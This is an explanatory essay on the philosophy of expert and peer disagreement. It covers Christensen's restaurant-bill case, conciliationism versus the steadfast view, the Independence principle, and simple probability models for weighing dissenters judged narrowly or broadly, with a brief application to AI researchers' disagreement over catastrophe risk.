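# Expert disagreement judged narrowly or broadly, and when dismissing dissenters is justified

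## When should another person's disagreement change your mind?

The epistemology of disagreement is the branch of philosophy that studies what you should believe after learning that someone else has considered the same question and reached a different answer. Much of the current debate grew out of papers from the mid-2000s, and its examples range from mental arithmetic to religion. The problem is most acute when experts disagree, because people who cannot settle the question themselves still have to decide how much weight to give each expert's opinion. Philosophers often start with a simpler case, a disagreement over a restaurant bill.

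In an example given in *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, you and a large group of friends decide to split a dinner bill. You work out in your head that each share is $35, but one of your friends, also working in her head, gets $40. You have known her for twenty years and know that she is as good at this as you are. Many philosophers think that you should now stop believing the share is $35, at least until somebody checks with a calculator.

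The case comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement*, by the philosopher David Christensen (2007), in which the diners got $43 and $45. Christensen specified that the two friends have split many bills before, that they usually agree, and that when they don't, each turns out to be right equally often. He also specified that neither is unusually tired tonight, has had more wine than the other, or feels more sure of the sum than usual. If one of these conditions changes, the answer may change too. For example, if your friend is on her fourth glass, you have a reason to prefer your own figure.

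### What the bill shows

Christensen answers in terms of credence, a degree of confidence in a claim from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). He thinks that once your friend has spoken, you should give the two figures roughly equal credence. You become less confident of $35 and more confident of $40, but you shouldn't conclude that the share is $37.50, a figure that neither of you calculated.

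Your friend is an epistemic peer, meaning someone about as likely as you to be right on the question at issue. Some philosophers instead define peers by their qualities. Ferrari and Pedersen, in *Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, require peers to be equally intelligent, thoughtful, competent and free from bias, and to know the relevant evidence equally well. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* argues for defining peers by their likelihood of being right, using the example of a professional mathematician and an ordinary adult who both multiply 4 by 12. The mathematician may surpass the other adult in all those respects and still be no more likely to get this answer right. A definition based on likelihood can also be used in calculations.

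Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, adds a refinement: ask how likely each of you is to be mistaken *supposing that you disagree*. That can give a different result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), you are very confident that global warming is happening, and you think that Taylor, whose opinion you haven't yet heard, is as likely as you to judge the matter correctly. Now imagine that she turns out to deny it. You might put the chance that you are right and she is wrong at 95%. So she was your peer before you heard her view, but on Elga's test she never was. Whether you may hold her answer against her in this way is a question about Independence, the principle that reasons for discounting a dissenter must not rest on the reasoning that is in dispute. (A dissenter is a person with some claim to expertise who rejects the view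 under discussion.)

The restaurant case involves two kinds of evidence. The printed total, the tip and the number of diners are first-order evidence, since they bear directly on what each person owes. Your friend's answer of $40 is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliably someone has judged the first-order evidence. Christensen, in an interview with 3:16 AM, called it "a weird, indirect sort of evidence", though some examples are familiar. Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, points out that a calculation done late in the evening deserves less confidence than the same calculation done when you are wide awake, even if every step is identical. Tiredness is higher-order evidence here because it affects how far you should trust your working but has no bearing on the bill itself.

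### Conciliationism and the steadfast view

According to conciliationism, learning that a peer disagrees with you should move your credence towards theirs. On its strictest form, the equal weight view, you should move halfway. If an agnostic has a credence of 0.5 that God exists and an atheist peer has 0.1, both should move to 0.3. On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your credence after learning that a peer disagrees.

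Elga argues for equal weight by imagining that you and a friend, whom you count as an equally good judge, watch a long series of horse races and write down who won each one. Nobody tells you the official results. Suppose you are entitled to be 70% confident that your notes are right whenever they conflict with hers. After enough conflicts, you would be entitled to near certainty that you have the better record and are therefore the better judge, even though you have only compared your notes with hers. Elga calls this absurd, and it is hard to disagree. He concludes that you were never entitled to the 70% confidence.

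One reply from defenders of the steadfast view is that the evidence may leave room for more than one reasonable credence. If 0.7 and something slightly lower are both reasonable, Kelly asks why either person should change their credence on meeting the other. This seems right for small gaps, but less convincing as the gap grows and more depends on it.

A second reply concerns the first-order evidence. Kelly imagines two people whose shared evidence supports a credence of only 0.3 in some hypothesis. Both misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They split the difference and settle on 0.8, but it would be odd if comparing two mistakes made that credence reasonable. Conciliationists can answer that the two responded properly to each other's opinions and that their mistake was in misreading the evidence. Conciliationists who answer this way can keep their rule for responding to disagreement,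 but they concede that following it doesn't guarantee a reasonable belief.

Another problem for conciliationism is that capable philosophers reject it, so by its own standard, its supporters should apparently become less sure of it.

The two camps are closer in practice than they sound. Kelly rejects the equal weight view but agrees with it in simple cases, such as when two equally sharp-eyed spectators disagree about who won a close race. He once held that someone who had judged the evidence correctly could largely disregard a peer who had not, but he now thinks that both the original evidence and the peer's disagreement count. The remaining dispute is mostly about how far you should move toward the peer's view.

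### The arithmetic of two verdicts

A simple model shows how much depends on your opinion of the other person. Take a question with two possible answers, and assume that nothing favours either answer before the two of you give your verdicts (even prior odds). Assume also that your mistakes are independent, so that your going wrong makes it no more likely that the other person goes wrong. You are right with probability *a*, the other person with probability *b*, and you disagree. Either you are right and they are wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *b*), or the reverse, which has probability (1 − *a*)*b*. Your credence in your own answer should then be

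*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*].

If you are both right 80% of the time, both products are 0.16, and your credence should be 0.5. If you are right 80% of the time and the other person 60%, the products are 0.32 and 0.12, and your credence should be about 0.73. The results for someone who is right 80% of the time are as follows.

| How often the other person is right | Your credence in your own answer |
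|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.73 |
| 70% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 95% | 0.17 |

The values in the right-hand column depend on how you rate the other person, not on what either of you argued. That rating can move you from being fairly confident in your answer to being fairly confident that you are wrong.

When you disagree with someone who is as reliable as you are, the probability that you are the one who is right is 0.5, whether you are each right 99% of the time or 55%. This fits Christensen's remark that an excellent record gives you virtually no reason to favour your own sum if your friend's record is just as good.

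The assumptions that there is no other evidence to consider and that one of you is right can both fail. If further evidence that neither of you has used favours your answer by 3 to 1, your two opinions cancel out and that evidence leaves you with a credence of 0.75. You may also both be wrong, since a bill has more than two possible totals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two students whose records show that, when their answers to a maths problem differ, each is right 40% of the time and neither is right the other 20%. When they learn that they disagree, each student's credence in their own answer should drop below 0.5.

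The model treats people as instruments with known error rates. Some philosophers resist thinking of oneself this way, and *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) explores the difficulties. If you do think of yourself this way, you apparently need a prior reason to consider yourself more reliable than another person before you can trust your own convictions over theirs.

Elga separates the question of how good an adviser's judgment is from the question of what to do with her opinion once you have rated it. The formula answers the second question. He doesn't answer the first, explaining that rating weather forecasters, dentists and gossipy neighbours is a huge subject that varies from field to field.

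### Numbers and shared sources

In another version of the restaurant case, all 20 other diners, who are your peers, also do the sum. Nineteen get $35, as you did, and one gets $40. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* holds that it isn't obvious that you must revise your belief, because the best explanation of the $40 answer is that the person made a mistake. The article recommends suspending belief only when peers are substantially divided, somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40.

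In the model, each person who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of their answer by four. Twenty people (you and the 19) got $35 and one got $40, so if those are the only possible answers, the odds for $35 are 4 to the power of 19, or about 275 billion to one.

No one at a dinner party could justify that much confidence, because it depends on assuming that the diners make mistakes independently. Suppose the 19 did no sums and read the figure off one diner's phone. They then count as one opinion, and with your own on the same side the odds for $35 fall to 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8. If they copied the figure from you, they add no evidence, and your credence returns to 0.5, as if only you and your friend had disagreed. Most real groups fall between full independence and pure copying. A diner who glanced at the total and would have objected to a silly figure adds some evidence, though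 less than one who did the sum from scratch. Even people who all work separately can share a source of error. If the waiter printed the wrong total, 20 careful diners will all be wrong.

You can't learn much from the number of experts who agree until you know how they formed their opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people pick up some religious, political and philosophical beliefs from where they grew up or studied, and agreement that comes from a shared background may deserve less weight. Kelly includes a precaution against shared influence in one of his examples. A mathematician finds a sound proof of an open conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time, making sure that none of them influences the others. Each calls the proof unsound. Kelly argues that she should lose confidence, even though she is right. He adds that the first colleague's disagreement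 must already count for something. If she could ignore it entirely, she would be just as confident when she went to the second colleague, could ignore his disagreement too, and so on through the whole profession.

### Discounting, dismissing and acting

Discounting a dissenter means giving their opinion less weight than your own or than other experts' opinions. In the model, you discount someone who is right 60% of the time when you are right 80% of the time, but their disagreement still lowers your confidence from 0.80 to 0.73. Dismissing a dissenter means giving their opinion no weight or declining to consider their arguments. Giving it no weight amounts to rating them no better than a coin toss, as in the top row of the table, which is a strong claim to make about anyone with relevant training. Elga's example of a bad adviser is a weather forecaster who has plenty of data but is dead drunk,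 and he says you shouldn't just ignore even her opinion.

Distrusting someone's judgment isn't enough to justify refusing to hear their arguments, because an argument can be good whoever makes it. A friend who is bad at arithmetic may still point out that you forgot the tip, and you can check that against the bill.

Deciding how to act differs from deciding what to believe. You can suspend judgment about which of two treatments is best for a patient, but if you postpone surgery while you think, the patient goes without it in the meantime. A small change in belief can also reverse what you should do. In another of Christensen's examples, two doctors disagree about which of two theories explains a patient's symptoms. One has a credence of 0.65 in theory A, the other 0.35, and each theory calls for a different treatment. The treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. At 0.65, the first doctor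 should prescribe it because it offers the better chance of saving the patient's life. If she moves to 0.5 out of respect for her colleague, and each treatment works equally well when its theory is true, the pain becomes a reason to prescribe the other treatment.

Capable AI researchers disagree in this way about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some on each side have given reasons for dismissing the other. Governments and companies cannot suspend judgment in practice, since doing nothing lets development go on as before. The diners had years of checked bills to tell them how good each of them was. No such record exists for predictions of AI catastrophe, so anyone rating these researchers has to judge them narrowly, by their competence on the exact question, or broadly, by general reasons to trust them. The choice of ratings matters even if we treat the dispute, crudely,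 as two independent verdicts on a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. An official who thinks the worried researcher is right 80% of the time and the unworried one 60% should have a credence of 0.73 that the danger is real. A colleague who has heard the same two people but swaps the ratings should have a credence of 0.27.

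## What is the difference between judging a dissenter narrowly and broadly?

A statement such as "she is right 80% of the time" means little until you know which questions it covers. A cardiologist might make the right diagnosis in 95% of all her cases, in 70% of the cases that involve one rare condition, and in only half of those she sees at the end of a night shift. If she disagrees with you at five in the morning about a patient who may have that condition, all three figures are true of her, but each would leave you with a different level of confidence in your own diagnosis.

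The 95% comes from a broad judgment, based on general reasons to trust a dissenter, such as ability, training, honesty and record across a field. The 70% comes from a narrow judgment, based on her competence on the specific question in dispute. The night shift is a separate factor that affects how well she is working today.

### Gressis's distinction

The philosopher Robert Gressis (2021), in *Broad and narrow epistemic standing*, used the same two words for a slightly different contrast. Your broad peer on a topic is generally as familiar with the evidence as you are and as good at handling it. Your narrow peer knows the evidence and handles it as well as you do on one particular occasion. Your friend at the restaurant can therefore be your broad peer in arithmetic but your narrow inferior tonight, because she made a slip, or your narrow superior, because you did.

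Gressis claims that philosophers have concentrated on broad standing, which tends to lead them to conciliationism, and that some of their best-known cases favour the steadfast view once you consider narrow standing. His explanation is that we learn about the two differently. You can learn someone's broad standing from her traits and her familiarity with the evidence, but to learn her narrow standing you have to examine the evidence she gives for her answer.

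The restaurant bill shows why this might matter. If you know only that your friend is as good at arithmetic as you are, her answer of $40 counts for as much as your $35. Now suppose she shows you her working, and you see that she added the tip twice. She is still as good at arithmetic as you are, but you are justified in keeping your answer.

The napkin could also have shown that she remembered the tip and you forgot it, in which case you should switch to $40. Attending to narrow standing favours whichever answer has the reasoning that looks better to you, even if that answer isn't yours. But you assess the reasoning with the same abilities that produced your answer. This does little harm with a napkin, where the mistake is obvious once somebody points it out, but it does more when the reasoning is long or disputed. Kelly's mathematician, who has a sound proof that every colleague calls unsound,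 could correctly find that none of their objections works and rate each of them as her narrow inferior. A mathematician with a subtly broken proof could go through the same steps and feel just as sure.

### This question or this occasion

Gressis's narrow standing concerns an occasion, while a narrow judgment as defined above concerns a question, and a person can be unreliable in one of these ways without the other. A friend on her fourth glass of wine is bad at all arithmetic tonight but will be good at it again tomorrow. The chemist and Nobel laureate Linus Pauling had a lasting problem with one topic. Tim Kenyon (2020), in *Peer Idealization and Internal Examples in the Epistemology of Disagreement*, counts Pauling as his superior on every topic in molecular biology except the effect of very large doses of vitamin C on human health. Pauling was obsessed with the supposed benefits, which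 later studies did not confirm, and Kenyon suspects that motivated reasoning kept him from taking in the evidence.

If a dissenter is unreliable only on this occasion, you can ask them again in the morning, but if they are unreliable on the question itself, you need to ask someone else.

Gressis's claim that philosophers have neglected the occasion needs some qualification. Christensen's restaurant case already rules out tiredness and extra wine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight factors that affect how likely someone is to answer correctly, and at least three of them (time spent, distractions and attentiveness) concern the occasion. Incentives do too. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person is trustworthy on the witness stand, under threat of a perjury charge, but perhaps not when answering the same question in private.

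You can check all of these circumstances without taking a view on the disputed question. You learn nothing about the bill by counting your friend's glasses of wine, but when you check the arithmetic on her napkin, you are redoing the sum. Whether you may then use the result to discount her answer depends on whether you accept Independence.

### Two definitions of a peer

The two usual definitions of an epistemic peer also differ in being broad or narrow. The broad one compares people's general qualities, and the narrow one compares their chances of being right. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* calls these the epistemic virtues view and the likelihood view. The mathematician who multiplies 4 by 12 is a problem for the epistemic virtues view, which ranks her above an ordinary adult who is just as likely to get 48.

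The epistemic virtues view can also be too generous. Suppose you and a brilliant colleague are equal in every general virtue, but she has a blind spot for one subject and you don't. The view is clearly wrong to count her as your peer on that subject.

The obvious fix is to require peers to be equal both in general virtues and in their virtues on the particular question. This handles the blind spot, because your colleague fails the added requirement, but not the multiplication, because the mathematician still surpasses the other adult in general virtues and so isn't a peer. To get both cases right, you have to drop the general requirement and compare only the virtues relevant to the question. But two people who have all the relevant virtues to the same extent will almost always be equally likely to be right, so the revised definition picks out the same people as the likelihood view.

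This seems to me a good argument for the likelihood view, but it doesn't make general traits useless. You want to know a person's narrow competence on one question, and often the only evidence you have is how they reason on similar ones. That is why *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* allows that we will often talk as if the epistemic virtues view were true.

### King on the rarity of peers

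If strict peers hardly ever meet, the debate over how to respond to them may have little to do with real disputes. Nathan King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?*, argues that this is how things are. He sets four conditions for an acknowledged peer disagreement:

- The two people hold opposite beliefs about the same claim.
- They have the same relevant evidence.
- They are equally disposed to respond to that evidence well.
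- They have good reason to think that all of this is so.

People often meet the first condition, though they may be using a word in two senses without noticing. The same-evidence condition is much harder to meet. King imagines two metaphysicians, Mike and Keith, who trained at similar schools, publish on the same problem and have argued about it at conferences and by letter. Each still knows some arguments that the other doesn't. To match their evidence, they would have to do what another of his pairs, Peter and David, do, which hardly anyone does in practice. Peter and David read the same books and articles, go to the same conferences and keep logs to make sure they spend equal time thinking about free will. If intuitions count as evidence, as some philosophers hold, even Peter and David don't have the same evidence, because each finds a different view of freedom intuitive and can't share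 that intuition with the other.

King's third condition concerns reliability on the matter at hand. Your golf caddy may have an IQ ten points below yours and still be the better judge of whether your five-foot putt will break to the left. One logician may be slightly cleverer than another and better at logic in general, yet no better at reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different. If the two disagree about an argument built on that kind of reasoning, they count as equals. These are narrow judgments, and King points out that the most straightforward way to support them, comparing track records, is often unavailable.

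One objection is that peers need not be exact duplicates. King replies that many disputants are far from equal even by ordinary standards. He adds that loose standards also cause a problem, because a small difference in evidence can be decisive. In his example, two detectives, Holmes and Mason, share all their evidence except one clue, which only Holmes has and which proves the defendant guilty. Holmes is surely entitled to keep his belief when Mason disagrees.

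King's argument depends heavily on his same-evidence condition, which the likelihood view does not need. Someone who has read less than you but judges better can be just as likely to be right. King allows differences in skill to cancel out, as when one scientist is better at logic and the other at reading instruments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this to evidence and everything else on its list. Exact equality also matters little once you think in credences. In the model of two verdicts from the previous section, if you are right 80% of the time and the dissenter 78%, your credence in your own answer should be 0.53, close to the 0.5 it should be when the dissenter is an exact peer.

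Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* offers another defence of the perfect symmetry in the standard cases, which is that philosophers idealise them on purpose to keep the problem of peer disagreement distinct from other problems. That defence is fair, but you still have to work out what to do about Mike and Keith.

King doesn't think the rarity of peers entitles people to keep their beliefs when others disagree. In most real disputes, you can see that the other person has different evidence or methods, but you can't tell whether theirs are better. He finds it plausible that keeping your belief is irrational if you have no reason to think you are better placed than the dissenter. The model supports this view. Suppose you are right 80% of the time and think it equally likely that the dissenter is right 70% or 90% of the time. You are sure she isn't your peer, since she is either worse or better.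 Your credence in your own answer should still be 0.5, because the formula uses only the average of the reliabilities you think she might have, which is 80%, the same as yours.

### Marking a dissenter with your own answers

Judging a dissenter narrowly means considering their record on the kind of question in dispute. That is the right record to consider, but it is usually short. A dissenter who got four out of ten earlier questions right may still be fairly reliable, since someone who is right 60% of the time on such questions would score four or lower about one time in six. Often there are not even ten earlier answers to check, because many important disputes concern questions that have come up once or not at all.

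Marking a dissenter's answers against your own when there is no answer key gives badly distorted results. Suppose you and a peer are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and your mistakes are independent. You will agree when you are both right (0.64) or both wrong (0.04), so by your marking she scores 68%. Someone far better than you, who is right 95% of the time, scores 77%. You would conclude that both of them are worse than you. Only someone who gave the same answers as you every time, including your mistakes, would get full marks.

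It is also hard to judge a dissenter when the two of you disagree about what counts as good evidence. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a "peer disagreement" mean?* argues that you can assess an opponent's capacity to know something only if you both already agree, at least tacitly, on what would justify a belief about it. Suppose one doctor trusts only randomised trials and another also trusts long clinical experience. Each can rate the other poorly on a disputed treatment, but only by assuming a standard that the other rejects. On this argument, such a rating can establish at most who is more likely to be right given certain assumptions.

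Kenyon discusses the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who called David Lewis a far better philosopher than herself and admitted that she couldn't refute his belief that other possible worlds are real, but still thought him wrong. Kenyon compares her position to his own on Pauling, because each thinks a more distinguished person was mistaken on one topic. I don't think the comparison holds up well. Researchers tested Pauling's claims about vitamin C, and Kenyon could read the results. No experiment bears on Lewis's possible worlds, so Elgin's low rating of him on that topic rests on little except her disagreement with him. She may be right. Kenyon is surely correct that even a great philosopher can go wrong on one topic for ordinary reasons, such as inattention or attachment to another theory, but that general possibility isn't evidence that Lewis did.

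When data are scarce, you can test people on related questions whose answers you can check. *How modest should you be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whose opinion to trust on whether sleeping pills work. Someone who knows the medical literature and handles evidence well on other medical questions deserves more trust on this one, and someone who has appealed to homeopathic arguments deserves less. You can make both judgments without knowing whether sleeping pills work. But the further the test questions are from the disputed one, the broader the judgment becomes.

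### The Gell-Mann check

There is usually plenty of evidence for judging a dissenter broadly, but a broad judgment extends trust to questions on which the person hasn't earned it. If Kenyon were choking, he would much rather have Andrew Wakefield beside him than someone with his own medical knowledge, because Wakefield went through medical school and once belonged to the Royal College of Surgeons. But Kenyon considers himself clearly the better judge of whether vaccines cause autism, the subject of Wakefield's fraudulent research, since he can report what medical researchers agree on and Wakefield can't or won't. Kenyon thinks philosophers are especially prone to overlook such gaps in a person's competence because they tend to picture philosophical ability as a single quantity. If it were, a great philosopher's failure on one topic would be baffling. He thinks philosophy takes dozens of separate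 skills, and that nobody is the best at all of them.

In his talk *Why Speculate*, the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described a similar habit among newspaper readers. They read a story on a subject they know well and are exasperated to find that the journalist has understood nothing and may even have swapped cause and effect. Then they turn to national or international affairs and read on, forgetting what they just learned about the paper. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and, he admitted, because the name made the effect sound more important.

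*Gell-Mann checks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes checking what a commentator says about a subject you know and adjusting your trust in the rest accordingly. The blogger had accepted what a philosophy teacher said until the teacher got nuclear power wrong, and then wondered whether the rest was nonsense too. On reflection this was too harsh, because a philosophy teacher doesn't claim to understand reactors. A bad story about nuclear power is stronger evidence against a newspaper's politics coverage, since newspapers claim to cover every subject with the same rigour. The blogger also thinks AI is hard for a newcomer to report on, so a newspaper's mistakes about AI are weaker evidence of its general quality than mistakes about economics would be.

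According to the post, the check works only to the extent that a person finds the truth the same way in different subjects. You also need to know the subject you are testing them on, or you are back to grading people against your own answers. One commenter under the post describes putting away the baseball analyst Bill James's books after seeing him use a political phrase the commenter disliked. Another commenter, also unimpressed by James, pointed out that you can criticise his statistics without bringing in his politics. The second commenter's method is better, because a check on another subject adds little when you can read someone's work on the question itself.

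Broad judgments also go wrong because of things unrelated to competence. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, applies research on cognitive bias to a version of the restaurant case with two diners, Bob and Anna. Anna has dressed for an art gala, and Bob, without realising it, lets her appearance raise his opinion of her arithmetic, or at least makes too little allowance for her last glass of wine. Psychologists call this a halo effect (the reverse is a horns effect). Betts thinks that a long shared history doesn't solve the problem, because Bob will remember more of the sums he got right than of those he got wrong. The example supports Betts's point that a track record should be kept outside the memories of the people it concerns. It doesn't establish that broad ratings are worthless, because the diners are invented and Betts doesn't estimate how large such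 errors are.

### Combining a broad record with a narrow one

You can combine the narrow and broad judgments if you have some evidence for each. Suppose a dissenter is right on 90% of questions across her field but, as before, on only four out of ten questions of the kind now in dispute. You can treat her field record as if it were some number of extra questions of the disputed kind. If you count it as 20 questions, it adds 18 right answers to her four, which gives 22 out of 30, or 0.73. If you count it as only 5 questions, it adds 4.5, which gives 8.5 out of 15, or 0.57.

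In general, if the field record is *r*, you count it as *w* questions, and she got *k* right out of *n* on the narrow kind, her estimated reliability is

(*wr* + *k*) / (*w* + *n*).

The table gives the result for several weights. Its last column shows what the model of two verdicts gives for someone who is right 80% of the time and disagrees with her.

| Field record counted as | Her estimated reliability | Your credence in your own answer |
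|---|---|---|
| 0 questions | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 5 questions | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 20 questions | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 100 questions | 0.85 | 0.41 |

If you give her field record a weight of zero, you ignore it and treat her as worse than a coin toss, so her disagreement makes you more confident. Ten questions are weak evidence for that. If you give it a weight of 100, you almost ignore the ten questions and should think she is more likely than you to be right.

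The weight should reflect how well skill carries over from the field to the narrow question, which has little to do with the length of the field record. Even a record of a thousand questions across the field may deserve a weight of only 5 if success on those questions is a poor guide to success on this kind. Ideally, you would set the weight by checking how everyone with a field record of about 90% does on the narrow questions. The weight should be high if most of them score close to 90% there too, and low if their scores are widely scattered. On the usual statistical model (a beta distribution), a weight of 20 corresponds to a typical spread of about 7 percentage points around the 90%, and a weight of 5 to about 12. If everyone does worse on the narrow questions because those questions are harder, you would also need to replace the 90% with a lower figure.

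Without such data, the weight is a matter of opinion and easy to abuse. People will be inclined to count the dissenter's field record as 20 questions if they like her conclusion and as 5 if they dislike it. Choosing a weight before you hear which side she takes, and using the same one for experts who agree with you, helps guard against this. The calculation also leaves out the circumstances of her answer, so the estimate needs adjusting afterwards if you know that she answered in a hurry or had a financial stake in the answer.

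The formula is least helpful when nobody has a narrow record, as with AI researchers who predict or deny a catastrophe. With no narrow questions to count, *k* and *n* are both zero, so the estimate is 0.90 whatever weight you choose. That gives the dissenter full credit for her field record on a kind of question where no one has tested her. A more cautious approach is to estimate the chance that her skill carries over at all. If you think the chance is even, and that otherwise she would do no better than a coin toss, her estimated reliability is halfway between 0.90 and 0.50, at 0.70. For someone who is right 80% of the time and disagrees with her, this raises the credence they should have in their own answer from 0.31 to 0.63.

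## Can the disagreement itself be a reason to discount the dissenter?

Suppose you put a researcher's reliability at 0.70, as in the last example, because she is equally likely to be someone who is right 90% of the time or someone who is just guessing. You have worked through a question yourself and have a credence of 0.95 in some claim. Then she tells you it is false.

Her denial is evidence against the claim, because she may be reliable, but it also looks like evidence against her reliability, because you think she is probably wrong. She would deny a true claim 10% of the time if she is reliable and 50% of the time if she is guessing, which averages 30%. She would deny a false claim 90% of the time if she is reliable and 50% if she is guessing, which averages 70%. Your odds on the claim were 19 to 1. Her denial multiplies them by 30/70, which leaves about 8 to 1, a credence of 0.89.

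Her rating falls too. With a credence of 0.95 in the claim, you would expect a reliable person to deny it only 14% of the time (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) and a guesser to deny it 50% of the time. Her denial therefore lowers the chance that she is reliable from 0.5 to 0.22, and her expected reliability on the next question from 0.70 to 0.59.

The arithmetic is correct, but some philosophers would object to the 0.95, because you got that figure from the reasoning she rejects and then used it to discount her judgment. If you instead set your reasoning aside and treat your answer as one more verdict from someone who is also right 70% of the time, the two verdicts cancel out, and your credence in the claim is 0.5.

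| | Starting from your 0.95 | Treating your answer as one 70% verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Your credence before she answers | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Your credence after she denies the claim | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Chance that she is reliable (0.50 before) | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Her expected reliability on the next question (0.70 before) | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Her expected reliability falls slightly even in the right-hand column, because a guesser is more likely than a reliable person to disagree with someone who is usually right. But if you are as unsure of your own skill as you are of hers, your expected reliability falls to 0.66 too. Both columns use the same rules of probability, and the dispute over Independence is about which starting point you are allowed to use.

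### Christensen's principle

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen states a principle called Independence. Someone deciding whether to change their opinion about a claim in light of another person's opinion must judge that other opinion "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind" their own initial belief.

Christensen wants to block a circular argument. A believer reasons that a claim is true, that a colleague who rejects it is therefore wrong, and that he can ignore her however good her record is. Anyone can argue like this about anything. Christensen points out that a non-expert could use it to dismiss a large group of people he regards as experts. In a stronger version, the believer also infers from the colleague's supposed error that she is unreliable on the topic, and so gives her a lower rating at the start of the next dispute. The left-hand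 column of the table shows a mild form of this version.

You can still consider the dissenter's training, her past record, who pays her and how late at night it is, because none of these depends on the disputed reasoning.

Christensen argues that we should sometimes set aside our reasoning even though it could be sound. In his example, he takes part in trials of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. He has never felt any effect, but on tapes of earlier sessions he sees himself heatedly defending obvious mistakes. He now takes a pill that has a 50% chance of being the drug, then solves a problem. He should be much less confident of his answer than usual, and the fact that the algebra looks right to him can't restore his confidence, since it would look right either way. Disagreement from a peer is similar but weaker evidence that one's reasoning may have gone wrong.

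In *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, Brauer notes that the phrase "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular episode of reasoning (a token) or any reasoning of that type. The difference matters if you do the restaurant sum again the next morning, because apparently only the first reading lets you use the new calculation to judge your friend's answer. That reading seems better for arithmetic, where a fresh attempt removes most slips. It helps less when a mistaken assumption would survive every attempt. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen (2019) concedes that existing versions of the principle tend to be vague or ambiguous and that a precise one is hard to state.

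### Elga's rule

Elga has a rule for finding the permitted starting point, and the philosopher Alastair Wilson quotes it in full in a critique. Under this rule, when you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, you should be exactly as confident in your answer as you would have been if asked to imagine the disagreement before thinking the issue through or hearing her opinion. The imagined disagreement should include whatever you have since learned about how the two of you came to disagree.

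Martin Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025) describes two copy-editors who count the errors in the same articles. In figures Justin adapts from the philosopher Carey, they agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree the other 10%. When they disagree, each is right half the time. If you are one of the editors, you should be 85% confident in your count before comparing it with your colleague's. Before either of you opens the article, you can also work out that your confidence should drop to 50% if your colleague announces a different number.

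The condition about circumstances lets you take account of anything unusual. If your colleague edited the article on a noisy train, the relevant question is who would probably be right if you disagreed and she had been working on a noisy train. You can't count her getting the number wrong as one of the circumstances, because you know that only by trusting your own count.

The rule is harder to apply to beliefs you have always had. Few people can remember a time before they had an opinion on the shape of the Earth, so "before" has to mean "leaving aside your reasoning about it". You then have to decide how much of what you know to leave aside.

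### Bootstrapping

Elga's main defence of giving peers equal weight is his horse-race argument that you can't discover you are the better judge just by comparing your notes with a friend's. If you favoured your own answers, your confidence that you were the better judge would grow quickly. If you are 70% confident in your own answer in each of ten unrelated disagreements, you should be 85% sure that you were right in most of them. After a hundred, you should be more than 99.99% sure.

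Doubt about the researcher builds up even faster. If she denies three unrelated claims that you each think 95% likely to be true, your estimate of the chance that she is reliable falls from 0.5 to 0.22, then to 0.07 and then to 0.02, though nobody has checked any of the answers. If she is just as confident that the claims are false and began with the same doubts about you, she will now think there is a 2% chance that you are reliable.

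Elga uses the argument against the extra weight view, on which you may favour your own assessment of the evidence because it is yours, and the right-reasons view, on which you may favour it if it is in fact correct. Kelly agrees that the argument defeats the extra weight view, since each friend could then treat the same conflicts as proof of her own superiority. He denies that it defeats a view on which the evidence matters, because such a view gives you no fixed 70% advantage. You should favour your answer in conflicts where your evidence is good and hers where it is poor.

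Kelly also thinks that Elga's ban on learning from disagreements goes too far. He describes a seminar in which a fellow student impresses you at the first meeting. You disagree often over the term, the student's arguments seem flimsy and his answers to objections seem evasive, and by the end you no longer count him as a peer. Surely you could be right to demote him, even though your only grounds are your disputes with him. Kelly adds that whether you are right depends on whether the student's arguments really are flimsy or you are too dogmatic to see their merits, and he admits that the two cases may feel the same to you.

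The example is persuasive, but Independence can accommodate much of it. You don't need to rely on your own view of the topic to notice that a student contradicts himself, misquotes the reading or answers the wrong question. Someone who agrees with him could notice the same things. If all you have is your sense that his conclusions are badly supported, the case for demoting him is much weaker.

Another of Kelly's objections is harder to answer. Elga allows you to deny someone the status of peer from the start if you disagree with them about too many related questions, as in his example of abortion. Kelly imagines learning a friend's moral opinions one at a time. If you hear the disagreements first, you never count her as a peer and may keep your views. If you hear the agreements first, you count her as a peer and may not demote her when the disagreements come up. You end up knowing the same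 things about her either way, so the order shouldn't matter. You could avoid this problem by rating her on all her answers at once, but you would still need a way to grade them.

### A share larger than the whole bill

Suppose you calculate that your share of the restaurant bill is $43, and your friend, whose record is as good as yours, says it is $450, more than the entire bill. Hardly anyone thinks you should give the two figures equal credence. According to Kelly, both Christensen and Elga accept that you may more or less dismiss her answer. But it is hard to explain why you may do this if you may not use your own reasoning against her.

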